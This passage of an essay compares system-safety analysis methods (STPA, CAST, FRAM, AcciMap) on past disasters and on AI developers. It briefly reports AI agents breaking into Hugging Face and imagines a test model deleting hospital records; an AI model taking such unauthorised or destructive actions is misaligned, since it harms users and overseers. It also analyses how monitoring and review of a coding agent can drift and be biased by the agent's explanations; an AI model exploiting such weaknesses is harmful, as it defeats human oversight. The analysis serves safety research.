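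The causes in the middle row are harder to find. An analyst might start with "Boeing's managers decide against simulator training when pilots would not recognize a software fault in time". One explanation is that the managers believed pilots would react within seconds. Another is the promise to Southwest, which put $100 million at stake for every hundred aircraft. The promise is as definite as Ostrel's release bonus, with an author, an amount and a condition. But it was in a sales contract, which an analyst working from engineering documents would have had little reason to read.

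The informal chain of command is in the middle row because an official diagram would not have shown it. NASA's organization chart would have shown a channel from the engineers to the mission managers. Only the people who used that channel could have told an analyst that a request might arrive by another route and not count.

Some causes move up a row if the analyst draws a larger diagram. NASA's budget, for example, becomes an ordinary control action if the diagram includes the White House and Congress, as it did when Leveson's group studied NASA's Independent Technical Authority after the accident. A larger diagram would not move the 1970s compromises up, because nobody in 2003 could have withdrawn them.

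Most of the causes are in the middle row, so whether the analyst finds them depends on how long they keep asking why. STAMP can represent nearly everything the investigators found, but STPA's four steps give the analyst little help in looking for it.

### The same causes in other disasters

Kroll and colleagues reviewed research on disasters in several industries and identified six recurring organizational problems. Four correspond closely to something in an STPA model.

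| Recurring problem | Example | Place in an STPA model |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Some people in NASA's and its contractors' teams knew before the *Challenger* launch that a seal could fail in the cold | Process model |
| Suppression of bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's response to its own stress test | Feedback path |
| Safe parts in an unsafe system | Investigators at Chernobyl found no specific component failure | The basic claim of STAMP |
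| Responsibility pushed onto operators | The pilots of Air France flight 447 took the blame for a problem between crew and autopilot | Responsibilities in the control structure |
| Incentives | Boeing and the 737 MAX | No place of its own |
| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion*, which was later lost | No place of its own |

An analyst can record incentives and time pressure as influences on someone's goals. But the diagram has no set place for them, so their omission is harder to notice than a missing feedback arrow.

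At Silicon Valley Bank, the feedback worked at first. The bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds, and then changed the assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off the run that destroyed it. In STPA terms, the controller received accurate feedback, but its goals gave it a reason to alter its process model, so testing more often would not have fixed the problem.

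Engineering X's *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, which draws on twelve major events, also found similar precursors across different accidents. It reports that organizations typically applied the lessons only within the industry directly involved, and often one at a time.

The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it seems because both, like Rasmussen, start with disasters. Kroll and colleagues also chose examples to illustrate each problem and say their list is not exhaustive.

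They are cautious about treating culture as a remedy. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to regard culture as something they can install, like an operating system. They argue that permission to raise a concern doesn't prevent an accident unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. The *Columbia* engineers were free to ask for pictures. Their question would have had some force under a rule that any request for pictures of suspected damage goes ahead unless the chief engineer refuses it in writing. An analyst could write such a rule as a constraint.

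### The step that CAST has and STPA lacks

Analysts who use CAST after an accident get more prompting about such causes. *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, by the software developer joelparkerhenderson, summarizes the five-step procedure from Leveson's CAST handbook.

| Step in CAST | Nearest equivalent in STPA |
|---|---|
| Assemble basic information about the loss, the hazards and the system boundary | Define the losses, hazards and boundary |
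| Model the existing control structure | Draw the control structure |
| Explain what each component contributed and why | Identify unsafe control actions and write loss scenarios |
| Look for flaws in the control structure as a whole | None |
| Recommend changes | Write constraints |

The fourth step of CAST has a list of topics to examine: communication and coordination, the safety information system (the company's records of hazards and trends), the design of safety management, culture, changes over time, economics, and the system's environment. STPA has no such list. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes four subtypes of loss scenario against which the analyst checks each unsafe control action. These concern the controller's behaviour, its feedback, the path its instructions take, and the process under control.

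An STPA analyst can cover culture and money while explaining each controller's behaviour, as CAST analysts do. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare tell CAST analysts to record, for every component, its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the contextual reasons for its behaviour and the flaws in its mental model. One likely reason CAST still has the extra step is that an economic pressure can affect many components at once. The Node 2 date, for example, affected managers, engineers and contractors. An analyst who considered each group separately could list the date three times as a minor detail, propose three minor remedies, and never ask whether the date was reasonable.

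Leveson's added step on how safeguards weaken over time narrows the difference, as do the *STPA Handbook*'s chapters on organizations and warning signs. But those chapters come after the main tutorial, and an analyst trained only on the tutorial could complete all four STPA steps without considering any of these topics.

An analyst could go through the seven topics on the CAST list once for the whole company. Adding them to each STPA entry would be impractical, because an STPA analyst has to consider many possible accidents, not just one as in CAST. A single pass would also be far less work than the 225 questions that Stringfellow's guidewords would generate at Ostrel. Under "economics", the analyst would consider the release bonus, the funding round and the rival's launch together, and might notice that all three favour the same early date.

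### AcciMap, HFACS and CAST

*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident* (2019) lists CAST as one of four methods that researchers have used widely since about 2000 to analyse accidents as products of a whole system. Two of the others are AcciMap and the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS).

Rasmussen, who also described how work moves towards the limit of safety, developed AcciMap. To make an AcciMap, the analyst draws the decisions and events behind an accident on several levels and connects them by cause and effect. The Joint Research Centre (2018), the European Commission's research service, describes a version whose levels run from government policy and budgeting down to equipment and surroundings. Guidance such as HPOG's *Introduction to AcciMap* adds prompts, including one about conflicting goals, for example safety and production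 or safety and budget.

HFACS is a checklist of categories based on Reason's model of organizational accidents. It has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision, and organizational influences. The last level covers resources, climate and processes inside the organization.

The methods therefore differ in where they would put the causes of the two accidents.

| Cause | AcciMap | HFACS | CAST |
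|---|---|---|---|
| Budget pressure on NASA from the government | On the level for government budgeting | No category above the organization | Under economics, or as a control action |
| The Node 2 launch date | As a conflict of goals | Under organizational processes | Under economics, or in a manager's context |
| The informal chain of command | As a cause of the cancelled request | Under organizational climate | Under communication and coordination |
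| Competition from Airbus | As an event that affected Boeing's managers | No category outside the organization | Under economics or the environment |

AcciMap has the fewest restrictions. Its arrows mean only that one thing contributed to another, so an analyst can draw one from Airbus's launch of a rival aircraft even though Airbus had no authority over Boeing. But these arrows don't prompt the analyst to ask the questions that STPA arrows do, such as what feedback should have come back. HFACS is probably the easiest to apply consistently to many accidents, but its standard categories leave out everything outside the organization.

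An analyst can miss a cause even when the method has a place for it. Underwood and Waterson (2013) write in *Systemic accident analysis* that some studies have reported that systemic methods gave insights beyond those in official investigation reports. But an analyst who starts from a finished report already has the investigators' findings, so the new analysis will almost inevitably be at least as full. Underwood and Waterson later applied AcciMap, STAMP and a model derived from Reason's work to a 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in England. They concluded that all three took a systems approach. STAMP reflected systems theory more clearly, and the other two presented findings more concisely.

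Results also depend on who does the analysis. Underwood and Waterson interviewed 42 safety experts in ten countries, and 36% mentioned the effect of an analyst's experience and training. They also note earlier findings that the systemic methods can be unreliable because they are qualitative, so two analysts may reach different results. Their sample was not representative, but the concern applies to the best demonstrations of CAST. Leveson herself applied the method in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* for a European benchmarking exercise, and a less experienced analyst might have found less.

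Accountability was the most common theme in the interviews, and 45% of participants said it influences how people analyse accidents. An organization that needs to establish who was responsible may have little use for a method that tries to explain behaviour without blame. Most of the practitioners had never heard of STAMP or AcciMap.

### Hindsight and the Future Combat Systems programme

All these comparisons benefit from hindsight. Foam destroyed the shuttle, so the *Columbia* table includes the belief that foam strikes were harmless. Dulac and colleagues report that at any time the shuttle had over 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems. It also had over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, some of them with a backup. An STPA analyst in 2002 might have recorded the foam as one line in a very long document.

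One way to correct for hindsight is to study organizations that avoid accidents, as researchers have done with "high-reliability organizations" such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Kroll and colleagues recommend several practices from that research, but Dulac and colleagues think the comparison is misleading. On a peacetime carrier, the main aim is to launch and land aircraft safely, and the crew can delay flights in bad weather without serious consequences. A company that needs revenue cannot put safety first so easily. If Dulac and colleagues are right, we can learn little from the carriers about how an organization resists commercial pressure, because they were under no such pressure when researchers studied them.

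An analyst could instead pick a past failure and try to reconstruct what STPA would have found beforehand. Blissett and Paglioni (2026), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Organizational Management*, tried this for Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme to develop 18 weapons and support systems linked by a common network. The programme formally began in 2003, and Boeing and SAIC were in charge of integrating the work of more than 500 other companies. The planned cost rose from $92 billion to over $200 billion, and the estimated size of the software rose from 33.7 million lines of code to 114 million. The Defense Department cancelled the programme in 2009.

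Blissett and Paglioni define five losses, including loss of feasible requirements, loss of technical expertise and the programme's cancellation. They link these to eight constraints the programme should have met, such as clear roles for the lead companies and their subcontractors, realistic cost estimates, and communication up and down the hierarchy. They draw a control structure that runs from Congress to the subcontractors and soldiers, and mark the weak or delayed feedback channels. They conclude that an early STPA could have exposed these problems.

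The study provides little support for that conclusion. Its eight constraints come mainly from a review of the programme that RAND, a research organization, published in 2012, three years after the cancellation. RAND found that communication up the hierarchy was late, and the first constraint requires that communication. The study's description of a well-run programme draws on the management philosophies of two companies and on recent US Navy reforms, some from 2024 and 2025. The study includes no table of unsafe control actions and no loss scenarios, so a reader cannot check whether the third and fourth steps would have produced useful findings. The CAST summary lists "could have" among the phrases that suggest hindsight bias.

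Some of the causes were nevertheless visible in 2003. A control structure would have clearly shown the unusual position of Boeing and SAIC. Congress's audit office warned that year that the schedule was difficult and critical technologies were immature. An analyst could have included both points without knowing how the programme would end.

Other causes would have been much harder to see. The Army's test command had a formal channel for sending its results to the programme manager, but RAND found that they often arrived late and filtered. A diagram drawn in 2003 would have shown this channel as a working feedback arrow. An analyst could have written a scenario in which somebody delayed the results, and could have asked for a deadline on reporting them, but could not have known that this arrow needed more attention than dozens of others. The programme also tended to put progress ahead of candid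 reporting, but interviews could reveal this only after work had begun.

Even a correct early warning might have had little effect. In 2003 the audit office proposed three ways to protect the Army's investment, and the programme continued for six more years. As at Walkerton, some of those in charge already had reason to know about the danger.

A better test would start with an analysis finished before the accident. joelparkerhenderson gives three reasons why an accident might occur despite an earlier STPA: the analysts missed the scenario, they found it but nobody put an effective control in place, or the system changed afterwards. Only the first counts directly against the analysis. If companies dated and kept their STPA documents, investigators could work out which reason applied, and after enough accidents they would know how often analysts had missed financial incentives or culture. Blissett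 and Paglioni also discuss the XM30, an infantry vehicle the Army is still developing. A dated STPA of that programme would be better evidence than another study of a programme that has already failed.

### Reports on AI incidents

AI developers now have incidents of their own to investigate. Mylius suggests that a developer with an existing STPA could begin a CAST investigation quickly, because both methods use the same kind of control structure. But investigators who reused the STPA's diagram would also start with its boundary. If Ostrel's analyst had left out the investors and the rival, the investigators would probably leave them out too. It would be safer to reconsider the boundary before using the old diagram.

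The question a company gives its investigators can also limit what they report about the organization. OpenAI asked METR to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An answer to such a question can be technically complete without explaining why a company ran a test on a given date, who could have postponed it, or what staff expected to happen to a colleague who asked for more time. An outsider can use the seven CAST topics to judge whether an incident report also covers the organization.

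Suppose a model that Ostrel is testing deletes records at a hospital taking part in the trial.

| Topic | What the report should explain | Where investigators could look |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and coordination | Whether the hospital and the safety lead had the same understanding of the trial | Messages between them |
| Safety information system | Whether anyone had recorded a similar fault before | Fault records from earlier models |
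| Safety management | Who could stop the trial, and whether they knew it | Written responsibilities and interviews |
| Culture | Whether testers had doubts they did not report | Confidential interviews, including former staff |
| Changes over time | Which checks had weakened since the first trial | Old and new test plans |
| Economics | Whether a bonus, customer or funding date depended on the trial | Contracts and board papers |
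| Environment | Whether a rival's launch had changed the schedule | Dates of announcements and decisions |

A report that covered only the model and its software could leave every row blank. That might be justified in a first report, since the company needs to repair the fault quickly and interviews take longer. But the economic row mostly requires documents the company already has, so leaving that row blank in a final report would be harder to justify.

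Kroll and colleagues suggest how the older causes might appear at AI developers. Targets may reward releases, safety reviewers may lack the power to stop a release, and findings may pass through the legal or public relations department. These are plausible, but their table gives no investigated AI incident as evidence for any of them, so investigators should treat them as possibilities to check.

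Investigators also need enough independence to ask about money. The CAST summary advises that the team be independent of the managers of the group where the events occurred and report to a higher level. At an AI developer, the financial pressure may come from the chief executive, and the team would then need to report to the board or someone outside the company.

An analyst at Ostrel could address this before any incident, because deciding what an investigation covers is a control action. The unsafe control action is "The chief executive limits an investigation to technical causes when the launch schedule may have contributed [H-1]." The constraint is that the board, not the chief executive, sets the terms of every serious investigation, and that those terms include contracts, bonuses and launch dates.

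## What published STPA analyses of AI organizations include

An analyst who applies STPA to an AI organization before anything has gone wrong must decide which people and pressures to include, without being able to work backwards from the damage as accident investigators can. Several researchers have published analyses of this kind, and their choices help to explain why an influence such as an investor or a rival may be missing.

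### Four analyses and their boundaries

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems: a tool that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin dispenser, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, compiled a general table of ways people could lose control of an AI system in use. They tried it on a fictional intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chats.

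*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues, June 2026) deals most directly with a frontier AI developer. It examines a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for the developer's own engineers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a program that applies written legal rules to help a Dutch city's caseworkers decide who can receive welfare benefits.

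Mylius writes that an STPA control structure should reflect a company's internal roles and organizational structure, and that a broad analysis could extend to senior leaders, regulators and suppliers of computing power.

| Analysis | System boundary | Controllers | Highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | The processes of developing and using each system | Development teams, a hospital database manager and, in some uses, the AI itself | Teams that build or use the system |
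| Barrett and colleagues | A system containing AI and the people who operate it | One human controller, such as a service provider's staff | The same human controller |
| Carlucci and colleagues (STPA only) | The developer | Safety and security staff, a software engineer, the coding agent | Safety and security staff |
| de Troya and colleagues | Avola and the bodies that govern it | Caseworkers, municipal departments, politicians | The national ministry and parliament |

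Incentives, competition and culture appear more often than the boundaries would suggest.

| Influence | Rismani and colleagues | Barrett and colleagues | Carlucci and colleagues | de Troya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives and deadlines | Deployment deadlines, among the unsafe control actions | Revenue and investors' interests, in loss scenarios | The personal cost of acting safely, in a loss scenario | Time pressure on caseworkers, in a loss scenario |
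| Competition | Not among the main examples | Safeguards relaxed for competitive advantage, in a loss scenario | No | Not in the four loss scenarios |
| Culture | Not among the main examples | Complacency after a period without accidents, in a loss scenario | Growing tolerance of warning signs, in a loss scenario | Undue trust in automated rules, in a loss scenario |
| Informal communication | Miscommunication between teams, among the unsafe control actions | Not in the main scenarios | Official reporting channels only | Campaigns by groups with no formal authority, in the description of stakeholders |

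Most of these entries are in loss scenarios, where an STPA analyst would also have found most of the organizational causes of the *Columbia* and 737 MAX accidents.

The similarity between the four analyses is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both papers on loss of control, and Roel Dobbe co-wrote the other two. Both loss-of-control teams also thank Mylius for his advice. The similarity could therefore come from a habit shared by a few researchers rather than from the method.

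### Three controllers at an AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside a developer as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes to the company's software and processes in time to prevent serious harm. They used public documents to model a typical developer, not any particular company.

In their STPA, safety and security staff can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The agent writes code and runs commands. That makes seven control actions, with stopping the agent counted twice because both the staff and the engineer can do it. All seven act on the agent, its output or the code. None belongs to a manager, so the third step could not produce an entry about a manager who sets targets or cuts the number of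 reviewers.

The seven actions lead to 22 unsafe control actions. The column for actions stopped too soon or applied too long is empty in every row. This is reasonable for stopping an agent, which takes only a moment, but a permission lasts until somebody withdraws it. The analysis partly covers this problem in another entry, about an engineer who fails to reduce excessive permissions.

Incentives appear in the fourth step, where one of the general loss scenarios is "Incentive Misalignment". In this scenario, a controller knows the safe action but would face negative organizational or personal consequences for taking it. Carlucci and colleagues link the scenario to four unsafe control actions, including one in which safety staff do not stop an agent that is producing harmful output. They don't identify who created those consequences.

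Who appears in the diagram affects which constraints the analyst can write. Suppose Ostrel also uses a coding agent and adds a second hazard, H-2: the agent can change the company's software in ways that staff cannot detect or reverse in time. An engineer sees the agent behaving strangely but doesn't stop it, because Ostrel ranks engineers by the number of tasks they complete. If the diagram includes only the engineer, the analyst can require the engineer to stop the agent even if doing so lowers their rank. If it also includes the engineering manager, the analyst can write this unsafe control action: "The engineering manager ranks engineers by completed tasks when stopping a suspicious agent would lower an engineer's rank [H-2]." Under the resulting constraint, stopping the agent would no longer lower the engineer's rank.

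The analysis includes investors only indirectly, through one of its six losses, "loss of revenue or shareholder value". It treats their money as something to protect, never as a source of pressure. Carlucci and colleagues leave loss of life and loss of control over critical infrastructure to a separate level of analysis because they regard these as losses to society, not the developer. A regulator would be easier to include at that level, since its job is to prevent losses that a company might otherwise ignore.

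The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 specific loss scenarios and a second instance to group them into 35 general types. They warn that using the model could have skewed which scenarios they considered. The grouping may also have removed details that a company would need, such as whose pay was at stake.

### FRAM and correlated control drift

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which studies how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm even when nothing has failed. A FRAM diagram shows activities, which the method calls functions, instead of controllers. The analyst describes each activity by up to six aspects:

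- **Input:** what starts the activity, or what it works on.
- **Output:** what it produces.
- **Precondition:** what must be true before it begins.
- **Resource:** what it uses.
- **Control:** what regulates it.
- **Time:** its deadlines and other time limits.

Two activities are connected when the output of one becomes, for example, an input or a resource for the other. The analyst then considers how each activity varies from day to day, and what could happen if several were done poorly, but still acceptably, at the same time. "Resonance" refers to the combined effect of variations that might each be harmless alone, such as a vague instruction, a hasty approval and a late warning.

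Carlucci and colleagues modelled four main activities: an engineer works with the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept the code, and a monitoring team looks for suspicious behaviour after each session. They also modelled two background activities, one that provides the computers and one that sets the policies. The safety team, the company's leaders and the security staff share responsibility for the policies, which the analysts assumed stay stable during a single coding task.

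The policies affect all four main activities, so a change in them can weaken several safeguards together. Carlucci and colleagues call this "correlated control drift". Over weeks or months, staff respond to the same pressures by making small adjustments that each seem reasonable. These pressures are productivity, trust in the agent and alert fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many false alarms.

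A calculation shows why the correlation matters. Suppose each of four safeguards at Ostrel misses one dangerous change in ten, and their mistakes are independent. One dangerous change in 10,000 then gets past all four. If Ostrel relaxes every safeguard until each misses two in ten, an auditor who checks them one at a time will see each error rate double, but the share of dangerous changes that get past all four will rise sixteenfold, to 16 in 10,000. If the safeguards also begin to miss the same changes, that share could be as high as two in ten.

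An STPA analyst could have found much of this drift by treating the people who set the policies as a controller. The table shows this analysis for the four adjustments that Carlucci and colleagues describe, which together cover every type of unsafe control action.

| Adjustment in the FRAM analysis | Possible STPA entry at Ostrel |
|---|---|
| Exceptions to the agent's permissions accumulate | The policy team keeps an exception in force when the task that needed it has ended [H-2] |
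| Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem | The policy team removes a rule when the agent can still do what the rule would detect [H-2] |
| Review requirements stay the same while the number of code changes grows | The policy team does not strengthen review when code changes outnumber what reviewers can check [H-2] |
| The agent's standing instructions stay the same after a model upgrade | The policy team updates the instructions several weeks after engineers have begun to use a more capable model [H-2] |

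The STPA therefore omitted policy-setting because of how the diagram was drawn, rather than any limit of STPA. But an analyst would not be able to tell from the four entries alone that one pressure lay behind all of them. This part of the omission is due to STPA's procedure, which lacks the step in which CAST analysts look for flaws in the whole control structure.

The FRAM analysis didn't fully capture the pressure either. In FRAM, a background activity has outputs but no inputs. Carlucci and colleagues bring policy-setting into the foreground to discuss drift, so they could have given it inputs, but they chose to list only its outputs in their table of aspects. As a result, the written explanation mentions productivity, alert fatigue and trust, but no arrow in the model leads from them to the people who set policies. The analysts could also have listed sprint deadlines and release schedules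 under "time", but they left them out to keep the model simple and covered their effects in the discussion of drift.

In other FRAM patterns, the agent itself influences the reviewers. The agent gives the reviewer an explanation along with its code, and even a careful reviewer may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. As the company accepts more of the agent's work, that work becomes part of the standard by which reviewers judge later code. The agent has no authority over the reviewers in either case. An STPA analyst could record the explanation as feedback that distorts the reviewer's process model.

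These patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of them occurs at a real developer. FRAM is meant for work that analysts have observed, but Carlucci and colleagues worked only from published descriptions of how the work should happen. A developer could test the drift pattern by tracking measures such as the age of permission exceptions and the number of code changes per reviewer. These measures could also serve as leading indicators.

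### Gaps in published governance

The STPA analysis includes no senior managers, and the FRAM model includes the company's leaders only as part of the group that sets policies. A third analysis, which uses Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), includes an executive with separate powers. A STECA analyst starts with a description of how a system should operate and looks for missing controllers, responsibilities or feedback. AI developers don't publish such a description as a single document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from existing law and companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and other documents.

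The resulting model has 21 control relationships and 15 controllers, including an executive in charge of safety. The analysts found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The published material describes monitoring and access restrictions in some detail but contains much less about who makes policy.

| Subject | What the published material describes | What it leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's access to sensitive systems | Tools that enforce the limits | Who sets and updates the limits |
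| Catastrophic risk from internal use | A legal duty in California to assess it and produce quarterly summaries | Who does this |
| Extent of the agent's use | A safety executive who can allow temporary use before a full audit | Who can later reduce or pause that use |
| Employees' concerns | Channels for reporting them | How employees learn what happened to their reports |

No one is named as responsible for reducing the agent's use, which seems especially relevant to competition. If a rival's launch led a company to use its agent more widely, an outsider could identify the executive who might approve the change, but not anyone responsible for reversing it. Employees who report problems also get no reply, which could affect culture because they may stop reporting them.

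Carlucci and colleagues note that a controller missing from public documents may still exist. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model in November 2026 supports this point, since someone there had the power to delay it. A gap in the documents is therefore only weak evidence that nobody holds a responsibility, though it is good evidence that outsiders cannot check whether anyone does.

Even in this larger model, the regulator only receives incident reports. It has no control actions, such as demanding a test or imposing a fine. Investors and rivals aren't controllers either.

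### How outside influences get into an analysis

Barrett and colleagues explicitly exclude management and regulation from their study, except where these affect the safety constraints that a human controller follows. But their loss scenarios include some of the strongest outside pressures in any of the four papers. Controllers may refuse to shut down an AI system because the company depends on it for revenue or competitive advantage, because powerful investors want a return, or because the decision-makers have staked their own reputations on it. Companies or countries may also relax safeguards to get ahead of others, or because they believe, after a lucky period without accidents, that the safeguards were unnecessary.

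The analyses could include these pressures, even though their sources lie outside the system boundary, by treating each one as a reason for a flaw in the controller's control algorithm. The remedy then applies to the person under pressure, as it does with the growth that Ostrel's investors expect.

Barrett and colleagues intend safety practitioners to use their table of causes as guidewords. In ordinary STPA, analysts have to think of causes such as dependence on revenue unaided, so the table would give them a useful prompt. Their account of why developers fail to agree on safety standards is less convincing. They refer to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which is about the difficulty of combining different people's rankings into one fair collective ranking. But companies in a race can fail to cooperate, as Ostrel and its rival did, even when they all prefer careful testing by everyone to hasty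 testing by everyone.

Rismani and colleagues had better access to the people involved. For the insulin system, the lead author met with two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. In one unsafe control action they identified, model developers might not have enough time to address safety requirements before a deployment deadline. They don't explain in this example who set the deadline or why it was so early.

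One reason may be that they drew boundaries partly around what the people they consulted said they could meaningfully control. That is sensible if the aim is to find changes a team can make, but it will usually exclude investors and rivals, because a development team doesn't control them.

De Troya and colleagues included higher layers in their diagram by inviting more kinds of people to help draw it. They started with the information about Avola in the city's public register of algorithms. Two municipal employees, two staff members from ombudsmen's offices and two people from civil society groups then corrected and extended the diagram in three-hour workshops.

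The municipal employees explained that the city's aldermen commission Avola and the register, and rely on reports from staff when they decide whether to approve a system. The employees added the city council, the ministry and both houses of parliament. The civil society participants focused on complaints, risk assessments and technical details. One pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers make decisions. De Troya and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may be short of time, and may hesitate to disagree with Avola because they must justify doing so in writing.

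A different group would probably have produced a different map, so an analyst's choice of participants can matter as much as the choice of method. Ombudsman staff added the least. One said their work was about "the human interest", while the map focused on the system. Nobody represented Avola's developers, and the four loss scenarios do not cover the contractor's commercial interests.

The paper also treats an influence as a control action. Civil society groups have no formal authority over the city, but the table of unsafe control actions includes their inability to contest Avola on technical grounds. This would not qualify under the *STPA Handbook*'s stricter definition. Including it helped the analysts notice that the groups lacked the information they needed. An analyst could get the same result without stretching the definition by recording the missing information as a broken feedback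 path.

This study is good evidence that STPA can include politicians and public pressure. It is less informative about AI developers, because a city running a welfare program doesn't face pressure from investors or competitors.

### Why an influence is missing

An influence can be absent from an STPA for three reasons. STPA may be unable to express it, the four steps may not prompt the analyst to look for it, or the analyst may have left it out of the diagram or lacked the necessary data. The table applies these explanations to the STPA by Carlucci and colleagues, not to their other two methods.

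| Missing influence | Can STPA express it? | Do the four steps prompt for it? | Did the diagram or the data exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' pay and targets | Yes, as a manager's control action | Only if the diagram includes the manager | Yes, the diagram has no manager and pay terms are seldom public |
| Investors' expectations | Yes, as part of an executive's goals, but not as a control action unless investors set terms | No | Yes, the diagram has no investors or executives |
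| A rival's launch | Yes, as news that affects a decision, but the rival's response needs a diagram of both companies | Only as a general "other input" | Yes, the boundary is the developer |
| Staff norms about raising doubts | Yes, through their effects on beliefs, decisions or feedback, but not as a control action | Only if the analyst keeps asking why | Yes, public documents are unlikely to reveal them |
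| Hints from managers | Yes, as an informal instruction | Only if somebody mentions them | Yes, for the same reason |
| One pressure that weakens several safeguards | Yes, in several loss scenarios | No | Partly, because the diagram has no policy-setter |

When an analysis leaves out incentives, competition or culture, the main reason is seldom that STPA cannot represent them. Leveson's group included Congress and the White House in its analysis of NASA, and de Troya and colleagues included a parliament. The clearest exceptions are expectations and norms that nobody issues, which an analyst can list as causes of an unsafe control action but not as unsafe control actions themselves. A race between companies is also hard to represent unless the analyst includes both companies in the control structure and looks for a controller above them.

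Carlucci and colleagues kept their model small mainly to make it manageable and easy to interpret. They had expected a lack of public information to limit them severely, but it was less of a problem than they had feared. A small model was reasonable for a demonstration of three methods, but because they chose to keep it small, the absence of a manager from it is not a finding about STPA.

The STPA procedure made this omission likely, so the analysts who drew the boundary are only partly to blame. The handbook advises analysts to put the boundary around what the system's designers can partly control, and Carlucci and colleagues followed that advice. It leads an analyst at a developer to exclude the rival, and no later step requires the analyst to reconsider.

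Repeating the analysis in stages could separate the explanations. The same analysts could first add a manager and a policy team to the diagram, then interview staff at a real developer, and finally use guidewords. An influence that appeared after the first change would have been missing because of the diagram, and one that appeared after the interviews would have been missing for lack of data. One that appeared only with guidewords would suggest a problem with the procedure. If the analysts knew about an influence and still had nowhere to record it, the problem would be with STPA itself.

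### What a developer may claim in a safety case

A developer that has completed an STPA can claim to have examined particular control actions within a stated boundary, using particular sources. It can list the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios it found and give evidence that its safeguards address them.

A developer cannot use an STPA analysis to claim that it has found every hazard. Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no method of hazard analysis can guarantee this. The developer also cannot use the analysis to claim that a hazard is unlikely. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because they had no data on how often anything occurred or how serious it would be. They describe their results as one defensible application of each method, since other analysts might draw different diagrams from the same sources. Their paper provides evidence about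 a typical company, reconstructed from documents, so a developer that cited it in a safety case would still need to analyse its own company.

The safety case should therefore include a coverage statement that names the influences the analysis left out. Ostrel's might read:

Ostrel's safety team completed an STPA of the company's coding agent on 4 December 2026, covering the agent's work from an engineer's first instruction until the code enters use. The controllers are the board, the chief executive, the policy team, the safety lead, engineering managers, engineers and the agent. The team read the company's policies and bonus terms, interviewed 14 current employees, and examined bonuses, staffing and deadlines as control actions. It considered news of rivals' launches as a possible reason for the chief executive's decisions. The diagram includes no regulator or other developer, so the analysis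 leaves out lobbying and rivals' responses to Ostrel. It also leaves out investors' unwritten expectations, because the team read the funding agreements but did not interview investors, and norms that current staff did not mention, because the team interviewed no former employees. Private messages and informal instructions are missing too, because the team relied on what people chose to report. Any of these influences could weaken a safeguard, and the analysis gives no evidence that the safeguards would withstand them. The safety lead will arrange interviews with former employees by 1 March 2027, and the team will reconsider the analysis's boundary before the next funding round and after any major launch by a rival.

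A reader can use the statement to decide what other evidence the safety case needs. For example, Ostrel might show that only the board can relax the agent's restrictions, whatever the reason for the request. That would protect against some pressures the team had not identified, though not against pressure on the board.

A company could abuse a coverage statement by listing every difficult subject as "out of scope" and going ahead anyway. An independent reviewer should therefore be able to reject the safety case if it omits an influence that could plausibly defeat a safeguard the case depends on. At Ostrel, omitting the investors' expectations would be a good reason to reject the case if the chief executive could still overrule the safety lead.

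The statement can also list only the omissions the company has noticed, so the reviewer should compare it with a list the company did not write, such as Stringfellow's guidewords or the topics in CAST. Some of the supporting evidence, such as details of gaps in monitoring, will be too sensitive to publish. Ostrel could publish its list of omissions and give the auditor the interview notes, contracts and diagrams needed to check it. Carlucci and colleagues recommend a similar division for operational data, with summaries in public reports and the full data available to an auditor in confidence.
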